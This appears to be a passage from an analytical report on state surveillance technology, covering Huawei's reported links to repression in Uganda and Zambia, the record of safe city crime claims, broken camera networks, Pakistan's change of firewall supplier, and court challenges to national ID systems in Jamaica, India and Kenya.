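Carter and Carter then tested whether the effect within democracies depends on particular checks on the government. A strong civil society, the rule of law, and free and independent media seemed to offer protection. Where these were weak, governments were more likely to shut down the internet or monitor social media than to filter websites or arrest people. Monitoring is harder for the public to notice, and shutdowns may be losing their stigma. In many years, India, the world's largest democracy, has shut down the internet more often than any other country.

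Countries with good courts usually also have a free press and active campaign groups, so it is hard to tell which of the three restrains the government. Carter and Carter do not try to rank them, and their example from Costa Rica involves several at once. President Carlos Alvarado quietly set up a unit that compiled confidential personal data from other government bodies. In 2020 prosecutors raided the presidential offices, senior officials resigned, the legislature held hearings and Alvarado disbanded the unit. Costa Rica is one of Huawei's largest customers, but Carter and Carter don't say that the unit used Huawei's equipment.

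An earlier version of the study, limited to Africa, suggested that Huawei's technology might slightly reduce human rights abuses in democracies. Carter and Carter describe that result as less consistently estimated. The global estimates for shutdowns and arrests are negative but too uncertain to confirm it.

### How much the estimates can tell us

All four outcomes concern the internet, and most of the money in the Huawei data went to communications. The study is therefore much better evidence about networks than about cameras. A government could use a safe city system to follow opposition politicians through the streets without changing any of these scores. The project data also end in 2017, before several of the larger African camera contracts.

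Expert scores may also be biased, because an expert who reads that a government has bought Huawei equipment may assume that it now spies on people more. Carter and Carter checked for this by testing whether Chinese aid, weapons and official finance had a similar effect on the scores, and found that they did not. But this doesn't rule out bias, since a Huawei network might lead an expert to expect more internet filtering in a way that a Chinese-built road would not. They also got similar results with Freedom House's scores, but those rely on expert judgement too. Direct measurements, such as counts of internet shutdowns or tests of which websites open in each country, would be more convincing.

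General growth in internet access doesn't seem to explain the results, since measures such as broadband subscriptions had no effect on repression. A change in a ruler's intentions is harder to rule out, as it was with the election results. The method matches countries on their past behaviour, so it can't account for a president's recent decision to silence critics. That decision could lead to both the purchase and more repression, even if the equipment never worked.

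Carter and Carter argue that the effects are probably larger than their estimates, because secret Huawei contracts put some buyers in the comparison group. Their point about missing contracts is reasonable, but a change in governments' intentions would make the estimates too high, so they aren't a reliable minimum.

### Uganda and Zambia

In Uganda the president's intentions changed before the main purchase. Parkinson, Bariyo and Chin (2019) reported in the Wall Street Journal that President Museveni faced protests in spring 2017 over his plan to abolish the presidential age limit, and that he told his police chief to ask China for help with digital surveillance. Ugandan officers visited Beijing and Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, and Huawei executives recommended that they look at a system in Algeria. In May 2018 Uganda signed a $126 million safe city contract with Huawei. The British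 bank Standard Chartered lent $104 million of that.

The most serious allegation, however, concerns phones rather than cameras. By late 2018 the opposition politician and singer Bobi Wine was drawing tens of thousands of people to concerts where he called on Museveni to resign. Police listened to his calls but couldn't follow the street slang he used with his team. Six intelligence officers then tried for days to access his encrypted messages with spyware, but failed. According to Ugandan security officials, Huawei technicians who worked in the same offices used the spyware to gain access within two days. The officers found a WhatsApp group that listed 11 members of parliament whom Wine planned to bring on stage. Hundreds of police went to the venue and arrested dozens of organisers and supporters.

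Zambia's security services were pursuing bloggers who ran a news site critical of President Edgar Lungu. Zambian officials told Parkinson and colleagues that Huawei staff got into the bloggers' Facebook pages and found their phone numbers. They said the staff then located the phones with another company's spyware and stayed in contact with the police who went to arrest the bloggers. Zambia's ruling party had already boasted about the operation on Facebook. Its post, quoted in The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019), said that police and "Chinese experts at Huawei have managed to track" four bloggers.

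Huawei rejected the allegations and said it had "neither the contracts, nor the capabilities" for such work. It also said it had never done business with the Zambian cybercrime unit involved. SecurityWeek's *Uganda, Zambia Deny Huawei Helped Spy on Political Opponents* reports that the Ugandan and Zambian governments also denied the story.

The Ugandan account depends mainly on unnamed officials, but the reporters also saw screenshots of Wine's messages and police documents that named the Huawei engineers. Uganda's government had confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with its police and intelligence agencies. In Zambia, a spokesman for the ruling party said on the record that the telecommunications regulator worked with Huawei to track people who spread "fake news". This evidence makes Huawei's complete denial hard to accept, though it doesn't confirm every detail.

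The reporters found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew about or approved the work, or that anyone was spying for Beijing. They also did not find that the operations depended on any special feature of Huawei's networks. In both cases, Huawei seems to have contributed skilled staff. Uganda already had the spyware, which was modelled on NSO's Pegasus, and Israeli government technicians had trained its officers to use it. One Ugandan official said the Israeli training was short and less sophisticated than what the Chinese provided. In Zambia, officials said that Huawei employees made up about half of the 40 people at the data centre where the cybercrime unit worked.

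A vendor's staff can therefore make another company's product more useful. A technician who sits beside a customer every day may help just because the customer asks and the employer wants the next contract, even if the technician doesn't share Beijing's political aims.

### Do safe city systems reduce crime?

Governments usually justify these systems as a way to fight crime, and Huawei has advertised large falls in crime in Kenya. An executive told a company summit in Nairobi that crime in the city had fallen by as much as 60 per cent in a year (Gibson, 2016, *Counting the economic benefit of safe cities*). Huawei put the fall at 46 per cent between 2014 and 2015 in the areas its system covered, citing the Kenya Police annual report.

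When CSIS checked the police figures, it found a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa, the other city with the system. By 2017, reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before installation. Huawei has since removed the 46 per cent claim from its website, according to Coda Story. Crime may have fallen more near the cameras than in the rest of the city, but Huawei did not publish the figures needed to check this.

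Another Huawei presentation, described by CSIS, is even harder to assess because it gave no dates or sources and named the place only as "XX Safe City". Huawei claimed that violent crime there fell by 15 per cent, police response times fell from 10 minutes to 4.5, and citizens' satisfaction rose from 60.2 to 98.3 per cent.

The record in Pakistan is mixed. In 2016, Islamabad opened a Huawei command centre with 1,950 cameras, at a cost of about $100 million. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Huawei’s Claims That It Makes Cities Safer Mostly Look Like Hype*, robberies, burglaries and thefts fell by 6.7 per cent that year and by less the next, but in 2018 they were 24 per cent above their 2015 level. Murders, burglaries and robberies then fell in the first eight months of 2019, so whether the system appears to have worked depends on the year chosen.

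Lahore installed 8,000 cameras in 2016. Crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose 6.5 per cent that year, but that figure is weak evidence of the cameras' effect, because most of Punjab's people live outside Lahore and the police published no separate figures for the city.

Huawei told Bloomberg Businessweek that before-and-after comparisons can mislead because its systems make police better at analysing crime. This is a fair objection, since recorded crime can rise while actual crime falls if an emergency call system makes crimes easier to report. But it also applies to Huawei's own before-and-after figures from Kenya. A better study would compare early and late adopters, using surveys of victims instead of police records.

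The Institute of Development Studies' 2026 study of 11 African countries found no compelling evidence of a reduction in serious crime or terrorism. According to the law firm CMS's *AI Enabled Mass Surveillance in Africa*, the study also reported that court records show few prosecutions secured with camera footage. This is evidence against the claim that footage regularly helps convict criminals. Police could still use the cameras to direct patrols or find a stolen car without the recording reaching a court.

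*How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (Global Voices, 2026) reports that the researchers also found cameras clustered where opposition parties organise and where protests have taken place. This could point to a political purpose, but city centres attract both protesters and thieves. To tell, we would need to know whether opposition areas have more cameras than other areas with as much crime.

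### Cameras that don't work

Many systems can't do much about crime or the opposition because they are broken. A parliamentary committee found half of Islamabad's cameras out of order. Fortune (2016) reported that Nigeria's $470 million police network had come to "next to nothing" after six years. The Nigerian news organisation ICIR inspected the cameras in Abuja and found that they had never worked and that thieves had taken cables, batteries and solar panels from many of them.

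Nairobi's police camera network worked at first but later fell into disrepair. At an inquest into the death of Rex Masai, who was killed during protests in June 2024, a police witness said that only about 20 per cent of the city's cameras were working. The Standard's *Key CCTV cameras were offline when Rex Masai was killed* reports that the maintenance contract had ended in 2019 and there were no technicians to repair the cameras. Construction of an expressway had also destroyed the fibre-optic cables that served them.

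Investigators and the police watchdog had both asked for recordings of the protests. The Standard's *Rex Masai inquest exposes Nairobi's crippled CCTV network* reports that the police had none, although demonstrators and officers had been all over the city centre. Police forces may have reasons to deny having such footage, but outsiders can check the expired contract and the damaged cables, and Kenya's interior minister, Kipchumba Murkomen, has also said that roadworks disrupted the system.

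Murkomen's overall description was more positive. He told the Senate that 1,899 surveillance cameras and 281 number-plate cameras gave "extensive" coverage of Nairobi and Mombasa. But he also said that after eight years the servers, storage and software had reached the end of their life and could no longer work reliably, according to The Standard's *Nairobi and Mombasa street cameras in good condition, Murkomen says*. A count of installed cameras would not show this.

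Some systems also lose their staff. Kenyans.co.ke's *Nairobians at Risk After Exposé on City CCTV Cameras* reports that the authorities closed the City Hall control room for the 42 cameras Nairobi bought in 2012 and withdrew the officers. The police cameras that Safaricom had installed, which were a separate network, were still working at that time.

A broken system can do harm even if nobody uses it for surveillance. Nigeria still has to repay the loan for its network. In Nairobi, the missing recordings might have helped establish who killed Masai. People may also avoid a protest because they think the cameras work, though this didn't deter the demonstrators in June 2024.

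### Does incapacity limit the harm or only delay it?

Feldstein argues that running a safe city system takes so many skilled people that most African governments can't reliably use one to subdue their populations. CSIS quotes him as saying that they lack both the institutional capacity and the resources. Kampala's plan to link more than 5,000 cameras to its new command centre supports his argument. If one officer could watch 20 camera feeds at once, watching them all would take 250 officers at a time, and more than 1,000 to cover every hour of the week. Face recognition reduces the number of people needed to watch, but somebody still has to maintain the equipment, keep the database current and act on the alerts.

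The opposing view is that governments learn to use these systems or hire people who already know how. Carter and Carter found that the effects of Huawei's technology in autocracies appeared after one or two years, then stayed stable or grew slightly. If most buyers remained unable to use the technology, we would expect little effect even after ten years. Uganda's officers overcame their lack of skill in two days, with help from people working in the same building.

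Both sides may be right about different uses. To break up one concert, the Ugandan police needed access to one WhatsApp group and enough officers to surround a beach club. Following everyone in a city is far harder. Carter and Carter note that shutting down the internet may also take less skill than surveillance. Their ten-year estimates fit this explanation, with the largest effect on shutdowns and the smallest on arrests, which require the police to identify and find particular people. But the effect on arrests could also be smaller because autocracies were already arresting as many online critics as they wanted.

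Attempts to repair broken systems are the best argument that incapacity only causes delay. Kenya is working with Safaricom to restore its broken cameras and extend the system to more towns. Ejike's *Federal Govt Inaugurates Team On $470m Security Camera Project* reports that Nigeria has appointed a team to oversee a private operator that is supposed to repair, upgrade and run its abandoned network. However, a repair plan doesn't guarantee a working system. Nigerian lawmakers who demanded an inquiry in 2025 called the network "non-functional", according to allAfrica's *Reps Probe $460m Abuja CCTV Project Funded By China Loan*. That was 15 years after the contract, almost twice as long as Kenya's equipment lasted before Murkomen declared it worn out. A delay that outlasts the equipment limits what the original purchase can do, although the government can always buy again.

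Systems that never worked could also help test whether the technology causes repression. If repression rose as much after governments bought these systems as after they bought working ones, the equipment could hardly be responsible, and a change in the government's intentions would be a better explanation. Researchers would need to know when each system started and stopped operating, which the main datasets don't record.

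They would also need to record who operates it, because a government that relies on a vendor's staff can quickly lose its new abilities. Ugandan officials said Huawei's representatives stopped coming to technical briefings after the Journal sent the company questions.

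## What happens when a supplier withdraws

A government that depends on its supplier could lose a surveillance system through sanctions, export controls or the supplier's refusal to continue, or it might find another supplier. The best-documented test is Pakistan's national internet filter. The Canadian company Sandvine left in 2023, and the Chinese company Geedge replaced it.

### Pakistan's two firewalls

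Pakistan first sought proposals for a national internet filter in 2012. Sandvine publicly promised not to bid, and Pakistani rights groups thanked it, Coda Story reports. Sandvine was supplying PTCL, the country's main distributor of bandwidth, by 2014, according to a former team leader on one of its projects. That work may have been ordinary traffic management. But in December 2018 Sandvine's local partner, Inbox Business Technologies, signed the $18.5 million contract for the filter. The regulator's tender had asked for a system to block unlawful content, including anything "blasphemous", "indecent" or "anti-state".

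Amnesty International's *Pakistan* (2025) reports that Sandvine's filter was installed in 2018 and replaced by Geedge's in 2023. But the contract was only signed on 12 December 2018, and an Inbox employee told Coda Story in 2019 that the system wasn't yet operational, so Sandvine's filter can only have run for about four years.

Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) draws on trade records, leaked Geedge documents and a year's work with newspapers and research groups. It describes an internal document showing that, by 8 December 2023, Geedge's new system was present at an international gateway in Karachi, two telephone exchanges and the landing station of an undersea cable. The document also records 650,000 entries for web addresses.

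Geedge ran an early version of its system on Sandvine equipment and reused fibre-optic cable taps from the American company Niagara Networks. A Hamson, a Pakistani company that had received shipments from Sandvine, helped to install and maintain Geedge's system. Sandvine's successor, AppLogic Networks, said in its defence that any reused hardware was off-the-shelf equipment with no capability unique to Sandvine. This also helps to explain why the change was easy, because a new supplier can install its own software on ordinary servers.

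The government seems to have lost little or no capability when Sandvine withdrew. Amnesty found that the new system can block VPNs, link website visits to a particular phone and SIM card, intercept unencrypted email and insert spyware into unencrypted web traffic. Some of these capabilities may not have been new, since researchers had earlier found Sandvine's equipment redirecting internet users in other countries to downloads containing spyware.

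Later measurements confirm that Pakistan can still block websites on a large scale. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) tested 6.9 million domains from the leak and found 113,796 of them blocked in Pakistan, compared with 3,131 in Myanmar, another Geedge customer. They don't attribute the blocking to Geedge's equipment, and Pakistan may use several suppliers at once. Lantern's *Pakistan*, a collection of notes on the leaked files, describes Huawei inspection equipment working beside Geedge's at some sites.

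Changing supplier cost money. The government held no public tender for the new filter, but Amnesty cites media reports that the government diverted an initial 5 billion rupees (about $17.9 million) from a research fund to a digital infrastructure initiative in November 2023. If all of that was spent on the filter, the replacement cost nearly as much as the original contract.

Lantern's notes also describe a software fault in July 2023 that caused data loss at a site whose code name probably refers to Pakistan. Pakistanis complained of slow internet in 2024, though Amnesty doesn't establish that the new firewall was responsible.

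### Did American sanctions drive Sandvine out?

The dates don't support the claim in some summaries of the leak that US sanctions caused Sandvine's departure. Global Voices writes that the company ended its contract under political pressure from sanctions, and Lantern concludes more broadly that exits under sanctions create openings for Chinese suppliers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Sandvine leaves Pakistan |
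| 8 December 2023 | Geedge's system is present at four Pakistani sites |
| 27 February 2024 | The United States publishes its listing of Sandvine |
| September 2024 | Sandvine says it has left 32 countries and will leave 24 more |
| 21 October 2024 | The United States removes Sandvine from the list |
| 31 March 2025 | Sandvine's deadline for ending service to Egypt's government |
| 31 December 2025 | Its deadline for other Egyptian customers and the remaining countries |

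The United States put Sandvine on the Entity List 81 days after the date of Geedge's status document. The Federal Register notice (2024) also attributes the listing to Sandvine's business in a different country, Egypt, where it supplied deep packet inspection technology to the government, which used it to block news and conduct mass monitoring of the web.

The listing therefore can't have caused Sandvine's exit from Pakistan, but fear of being listed might have. American officials could have warned the company privately, although there is no public evidence that they did. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) says only that Sandvine quit "amid growing scrutiny of its work there".

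Pakistan may also have been planning to replace Sandvine already. According to Lantern's notes, two of Geedge's internal timelines list a 2021 project in an unnamed South Asian country, one dating it to May and the other to August. Pakistan is the only South Asian country among Geedge's identified foreign customers, but one customer remains unidentified. If the project was in Pakistan, Geedge had a project there about two years before Sandvine left. The case would then be weaker evidence about what happens when a supplier leaves unexpectedly, because the customer already had an alternative.

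### What the listing did change

The listing had a much clearer effect on Sandvine itself. Gallagher (2024) reported in *Francisco Partners Ends Ownership of Crisis-Plagued Sandvine* that the company's American owner gave it up within six months. In September 2024 Sandvine announced that its chief executive would step down and that it would leave all countries it considered non-democratic or too dangerous for digital rights. In the announcement, now on AppLogic Networks' website, it admitted that governments had misused its products and that its earlier responses had been insufficient.

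The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024) presents the case as proof that sanctions work. The sanctions did make Sandvine change its behaviour. But the Bureau doesn't report what happened to the filters in the 56 countries on the company's exit list, and without that we can't know whether the sanctions reduced censorship.

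Egypt shows how hard it is to find out whether a system still works after its supplier leaves. AppLogic Networks (2026) says that Sandvine completed its exit on schedule and that neither company owns any hardware in Egypt. But customers own the equipment they have bought, so it could still be there and working. Access Now (2026) has asked for evidence of the exit and an account of the hardware left behind. AppLogic says that customers need a licence to use its blocking and redirection features. If Egypt's licences expired with the contract, those features may have stopped working, but AppLogic doesn't say whether the licences expired.

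The schedule also gave Egypt's government about six months to prepare, and the other customers about fifteen. Sandvine had a good reason to give notice, because its equipment also manages ordinary traffic and a sudden exit could have disrupted the internet for millions of people. But the same notice gives a censor time to buy a replacement.

### Companies that refuse to sell

Some companies have restricted their sales without waiting for sanctions. Of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' face recognition data, three have announced bans. Microsoft was the first, in 2018, and doesn't sell the technology to police departments. Google doesn't sell it to any government, while IBM's ban depends on the type of regime.

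Beraja and colleagues conclude that these American bans don't explain why China's sales tilt towards autocracies and weak democracies. If the bans had caused the tilt by leaving non-democracies with little choice but to buy from China, it should have appeared only after they began. But it was already there in deals from before 2018, though somewhat smaller. American sales were, if anything, more concentrated in strong democracies before the bans than in the full period.

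The terms of the bans support that conclusion. Only IBM's distinguishes between political systems, so Microsoft's and Google's should reduce their sales in democracies too. A government that all three refused could still try to buy from the other 20 American companies, or from sellers in dozens of other countries.

The statistical test is weaker support, because the pre-2018 estimate for China is not significant at the usual threshold and may result from a copying error. The bans could still have added a few points to China's tilt after 2018. But there is no good evidence that the bans created the tilt, or that they kept face recognition from governments that wanted it.

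### When withdrawal does cost something

Russia's telephone and internet companies were hurt more than Pakistan's censors, although the equipment they lost was for communications rather than surveillance. Cisco, Nokia and Ericsson decided to leave Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Kolomychenko (2024) reports in *The Impact and Limits of Sanctions on Russia's Telecoms Industry* that Cisco destroyed spare parts worth 1.9 billion roubles. Russian operators had spent tens of millions of dollars on stockpiles, which Kolomychenko expected to last until the end of 2024 at most.

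The operators then tried importing Western equipment through intermediaries, buying lesser-known Asian and Israeli brands, and using Russian products, many of which were Chinese devices with a Russian label. None of these fully met their needs. Costs rose, competing operators discussed sharing base stations, and some considered giving up on 5G.

Even so, Kolomychenko expected the existing networks to work normally for at least another decade. Withdrawal mainly prevented Russia from expanding and modernising its networks. Much of the harm fell on ordinary customers, who faced higher prices and cancelled plans for remote areas. The government gained a reason to push operators towards domestic equipment, which suited its aim of a "sovereign" Russian internet.

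Russia probably had more trouble than Pakistan because several leading suppliers left at almost the same time, and because a mobile network needs large amounts of specialised equipment all over the country, while a filter needs servers at far fewer points where traffic passes.

Spyware can be easier to take away. Paragon's product depends on frequent updates, so the Italian intelligence services probably lost the use of it soon after the company cancelled their contracts. But a government that loses one spyware product may soon replace it. Customers of declining spyware companies have found new suppliers before, and the American restrictions on NSO left other sellers in business.

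### What decides the outcome

How long a government goes without a system depends on how long the old one works without support and how long a replacement takes. Suppose a new filter would take 12 months to install. If the old one keeps working for 18 months after its supplier leaves, the government loses only money. If the old one fails after three months, the government has no filter for the next nine months.

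The more rival sellers there are, the sooner a government is likely to replace a supplier that withdraws. In a letter to a human rights group, AppLogic Networks says that thousands of networking products can block sites and redirect traffic. The company has an interest in making its technology sound ordinary, but Pakistan's experience suggests it is right about basic filtering. AppLogic also calls itself the only networking vendor that has chosen to do business in democracies. If that is true, a government it turns away can approach many other companies. Replacement is also faster when the new supplier can reuse the existing servers and cable taps, and when a local contractor already knows the sites.

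How long the old system keeps working depends partly on what it does. Without updates, a filter can keep blocking a newspaper's website for years, because the address rarely changes, but it gets worse at blocking VPNs much sooner. A supplier's departure may therefore help people who use VPNs well before it helps anyone else. Geedge appears to expect that its staff will still be needed. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* describes job advertisements for postings of three to six months in Pakistan and other countries.

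Capable engineers can keep a system going after its supplier has left. In September 2020 Sandvine cancelled a deal with Belarus after finding custom code in its products that hindered the flow of information during the presidential election. Somebody had evidently adapted the equipment for censorship. Sandvine stopped providing updates and technical help, but a spokesman said the equipment would remain usable in the short term (Gallager 2020, *Francisco-Backed Sandvine Nixes Belarus Deal, Citing Abuses*).

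If a government lacks such engineers, losing routine support can do more damage than sanctions. Most of Nairobi's police cameras stopped working, partly because a maintenance contract had ended, although nobody had tried to deny Kenya the system.

Lock-in makes a supplier's departure dangerous for the buyer. Pakistan could change web filters fairly easily because it kept its servers and local contractor, and because a list of banned websites can be loaded into another supplier's system. A digital ID system is harder to move because a new supplier may be unable to read the old one's fingerprint templates.

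Pakistan may now be more dependent on Geedge than it was on Sandvine. According to Lantern's notes, Geedge's software uses records from four mobile phone companies to match internet traffic with phone numbers, so that officials can apply blocking rules to particular subscribers. Another supplier would have to rebuild those connections. Geedge could therefore cause trouble by leaving, but it is a Chinese company, and Western governments have much less influence over it than they had over Sandvine.

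Outsiders may have some influence over Geedge, a Chinese exporter of censorship technology, through its suppliers. Amnesty says that Geedge's servers won't operate without a licensing component from the French company Thales. Thales confirmed that Geedge was a client but denied that Geedge's software needed its product, according to Follow the Money's *China exports censorship tech to authoritarian regimes* (2025). Even if Amnesty is right, cutting off the component might only delay Geedge, which controls its own source code and could probably write a different licence check.

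A refusal to supply is most likely to deny a government a capability if it comes before installation and the main rival sellers join in. Once a system is running, withdrawal is also more likely to work if the product soon fails without updates and the buyer can't maintain it alone. Few of these conditions held in Pakistan. Sandvine left after the country's filter was installed, Geedge was willing to take its place, and much of the equipment was reusable.

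## What has stopped or changed adoption: courts, legislatures and lenders

Courts in Jamaica and Kenya have halted national ID systems that suppliers were ready to deliver and governments still wanted. Both governments returned with new versions. By November 2026 a Jamaican pastor was in court over whether people are free to refuse the ID, much the same issue as in 2018. India's Supreme Court let Aadhaar continue but limited its use. Costa Rica's president closed a data unit after a public outcry, days before prosecutors raided his offices.

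### Jamaica's compulsory ID

Jamaica's parliament passed an identification law in November 2017 with 268 amendments and the opposition absent, according to a timeline in the Jamaica Gleaner (2019). The law required every citizen and resident to enrol, made it a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse, and made the ID number necessary for getting services from public bodies. It received assent on 8 December, the day the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) approved a $68 million loan for the system. OpenGlobalRights' *Reforming digital identification in Jamaica's low-trust environment* reports that the government put the bank's funding deadline ahead of public consultation.

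Julian Robinson, an opposition MP in Jamaica, sued over the country's national ID law in May 2018. He supported a national ID but argued that parts of the law violated constitutional rights, including privacy. The attorney general replied that the case was premature because the law was not yet in force and a data protection law was still to come. But Jamaica's constitution lets people sue over rights that are "likely to be" violated, so Robinson could sue before the government took anyone's fingerprints.

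Robinson won in April 2019. In the Supreme Court of Jamaica's *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), Chief Justice Bryan Sykes treats the compulsory collection of fingerprints or iris scans as a search, which the state has to justify. The state's evidence was one affidavit with a policy paper attached, and it did not explain why a voluntary system would fail. The only advantage Sykes could find in compulsion was that more people would enrol, and sooner.

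Sykes also objected to how the government would use the data. A single number would link records held by separate agencies, so officials could build a profile of each person. Outside organisations could get access to the database, although they needed only to confirm someone's identity. The maximum fine for misusing what they learned was 500,000 Jamaican dollars (roughly US$4,000), which a company might treat as a business cost. The law also did not provide for independent audits of the ID authority. Sykes thought these problems with storage and access would have made even a voluntary scheme unconstitutional.

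The government did not appeal. Its supplier, a consortium led by Productive Business Solutions, had a $31.8 million contract. In *Speech by the Prime Minister*, Andrew Holness (2019) said the consortium would go ahead with $6.4 million of work on passport security and online birth certificates, while the rest waited for a new law. The ID component made up only a fifth of the IDB loan, so the ruling left most of the project intact.

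Parliament examined the second bill more carefully. A joint committee held 31 meetings on it, as the Parliament of Jamaica records, and received more than 100 written submissions. The lower house passed the bill in October 2021 with opposition support, according to CVM TV's *House of Representatives passes NIDS Bill*. Under *The National Identification and Registration Act, 2021*, officials must tell applicants that enrolment is voluntary and that they can cancel it, although the authority may keep some of their data. The Act also created an appeal tribunal and an inspectorate whose directions the authority must follow.

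But Jamaica's government refused to include a clause to stop the ID from becoming compulsory in practice. This seemed to matter little at first. In July 2026 all ten members of the bankers' association accepted the card, but they also accepted passports, driving licences and voter cards (Jamaica Gleaner, *NIDS ID gaining traction... but privacy concerns and public trust issues persist*, 2026).

After Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025, the government then required people to register for the ID to get relief. The Jamaica Gleaner's *RELIEF LAWSUIT* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Shuttleworth, a pastor, has asked the Supreme Court to quash the requirement. The threat of losing aid may put more pressure on a family whose house has lost its roof than the old criminal penalty did.

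Holness says the ID numbers will prevent fraud and duplicate payments. RJR News' *NIA Wary Of NIDs Requirement For Receiving Hurricane Relief* reports that Gavin Myers of the watchdog National Integrity Action calls strict identification checks after a disaster counterproductive. The Auditor General had found weak control of donated money and supplies at the disaster agency. Officials can use ID numbers to catch a person claiming twice, but not to detect someone taking roofing sheets from a warehouse. The government's case therefore depends on how much of the loss comes from false claims.

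### India's limits on Aadhaar

K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, brought a case against Aadhaar in 2012, three years after the system's launch. By the time the Supreme Court ruled in September 2018, Aadhaar held data on about 1.2 billion people. The challengers argued that the system violated the right to privacy, which the same court had recognised as fundamental in 2017.

A majority of the Indian judges upheld most of Aadhaar after hearing extensive evidence about how it worked. According to the Jamaican judgment, which compares the two countries' laws in detail, the Indian judges accepted that Aadhaar collected the minimum data necessary, kept it in separate stores and did not record why someone was proving their identity.

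However, the judges required several changes. People who had no number, or whose fingerprints or irises no longer matched, had to be able to claim benefits with other identification. Schools could not demand Aadhaar for admission, and children could opt out when they became adults. The judges also struck down part of a section that let private companies use Aadhaar for "any purpose", because it would allow them to exploit people's data commercially.

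Justice D. Y. Chandrachud dissented, partly because the law created no independent regulator. Sykes preferred this dissent to the majority's view, and its reasoning helped to defeat the Jamaican law seven months after the Indian ruling. Legal objections to digital ID can evidently spread between countries, as the systems do.

India's Supreme Court never stopped Aadhaar, so the system continued under the same name. The government has since recovered some of what it lost in the court's judgment. In 2019 parliament changed the law so that banks and phone companies could again use Aadhaar to identify customers who volunteered it. In 2021 the court declined to reconsider its judgment, and new rules in January 2025 opened Aadhaar checks to a wider range of private services.

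### Kenya's two digital IDs

In 2019, Kenya's government collected data from more than 35 million people for an ID called Huduma Namba. Groups including the Nubian Rights Forum, which represents a minority that has long struggled to get Kenyan papers, challenged it on grounds of privacy and discrimination. In January 2020, the High Court barred the government from collecting DNA and location data for the ID, and said the system could continue only under a proper legal framework.

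The government began issuing cards later that year. The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional law group, went back to court and won in October 2021. The judge found that the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment, which Kenyan law requires before any high-risk use of personal data. The government that took office in 2022 replaced Huduma Namba with a similar system called Maisha Namba.

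Katiba challenged the new ID on the same ground, and the court halted the rollout in December 2023, as Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* reports. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Suspends Rollout of New Digital IDs* quotes the judge as finding "an arguable case" that deserved a full hearing, but he had not yet decided whether the system was lawful.

The halt also stopped the government from issuing ordinary identity cards. About 10,000 Kenyans apply for a card each day, according to official figures in Biometric Update's *Kenyans suffer huge ID card backlog*. When the judge let printing resume in February 2024, 600,000 applications were waiting, according to Biometric Update's *Maisha Namba issuance to resume as Kenyan High Court lifts injunction*. That is about 60 days of applications at the official rate.

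Another group, Haki na Sheria, obtained a second pause on 25 July 2024, after the government announced a mass biometric enrolment campaign. Justice Lawrence Mugambi reasoned that the harm would be hard to undo if the system later proved unconstitutional, according to Biometric Update's *Kenyan high court pauses national digital ID for third time*. Eighteen days later he lifted the pause because a long halt would also harm the public, as Biometric Update's *Kenya's digital ID delivery back on* reports. That decision applied only while the case continued, and it is unclear whether a court has since ruled on the system itself.

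### Costa Rica's presidential data unit

Costa Rican President Carlos Alvarado's data unit had only three officials and was much smaller than these ID systems. The public learned of it in February 2020 from a decree that seemed to give the unit access to confidential information. After an outcry, Alvarado repealed the decree within days, which closed the unit. The country's ombudswoman, Catalina Crespo, still opened an inquiry and asked prosecutors for support, according to The Tico Times' *Authorities begin investigation into Costa Rica data analysis unit* (2020).

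Four days later, prosecutors carried out ten raids on suspicion that the unit had violated people's privacy. The Tico Times' *Prosecutor's Office raids Costa Rican presidency for alleged violation of citizens' privacy* (2020) says they were investigating eight people, including the president. The Tico Times' *Costa Rican government denies violating private information with data unit* (2020) reports that prosecutors took two phones and a computer from the president. One of his ministers, Víctor Morales, denied that the unit had ever seen bank, tax or medical records but admitted the decree was "technically weak and inaccurate".

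No successor to the unit has been widely reported. Alvarado admitted "errors" in how he set it up, according to Q Costa Rica's *President acknowledges mistake with UPAD, but leaves more questions than answers*. But he defended its purpose before a legislative inquiry a year later, according to The Tico Times' *President Alvarado testifies in response to data-collection controversy* (2021). Prosecutors later asked the Supreme Court to lift his immunity so he could stand trial, and the state's lawyers sought 20 million colones (about $30,000) in damages, according to Teletica, but neither request proves he broke the law.

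Robinson's lawsuit in Jamaica took 11 months, but public pressure closed the Costa Rican unit within days of people hearing about it, before any court had ruled or any investigator had seized a computer. The unit was also easy to close because nobody needed it to get a card or a benefit.

### Data protection laws

The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws as of early 2023. Kenya's law was useful to Katiba because it contained a specific duty that a court could check. It is easier to prove that a ministry never wrote an impact assessment than that an ID system is a disproportionate invasion of privacy. But a missing assessment is also easier for the government to fix, by writing one and continuing with the system.

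Governments often pass data protection laws after they have collected the data, as Nigeria did. Kenya's law took effect in November 2019, months after the mass enrolment for Huduma Namba, though the court applied it to the enrolment anyway. India passed its law in 2023, 14 years after launching Aadhaar, and most of the law's duties do not apply until May 2027.

They also differ in how independent the regulator is. Sykes wanted a body that could examine the ID authority, punish it and report to an institution outside it. Jamaica's new inspectorate can give the authority binding directions, but a minister can also direct the authority's general policy. In India, the central government appoints the members of the data protection board, which may have to rule on complaints against that government.

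Security exemptions can weaken even an independent regulator. India's law lets the government exempt whole agencies on grounds such as security and public order. Jamaica's 2017 law required the authority to get a judge's approval before disclosing someone's identity data for national security, but it did not define national security or require anyone to tell that person. Indian courts have treated national security as a question of policy rather than law. Sykes warned that if Jamaican judges did the same, their approval would offer little protection.

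Exemptions that don't mention security can also be dangerous. Mauritius's Supreme Court found that the country's data protection law let people obtain personal data without a judge's permission, just by saying they needed it for legal advice. It concluded that storing citizens' ID data under such rules was disproportionate, and the Privy Council, the country's final court of appeal, did not reverse that finding.

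The best-known rulings are about ID systems, perhaps partly because police camera systems are more likely than ID cards to benefit from security exemptions. Another reason is that everyone who has to enrol in an ID system knows about it and can sue, while people rarely know when the police have searched for their face.

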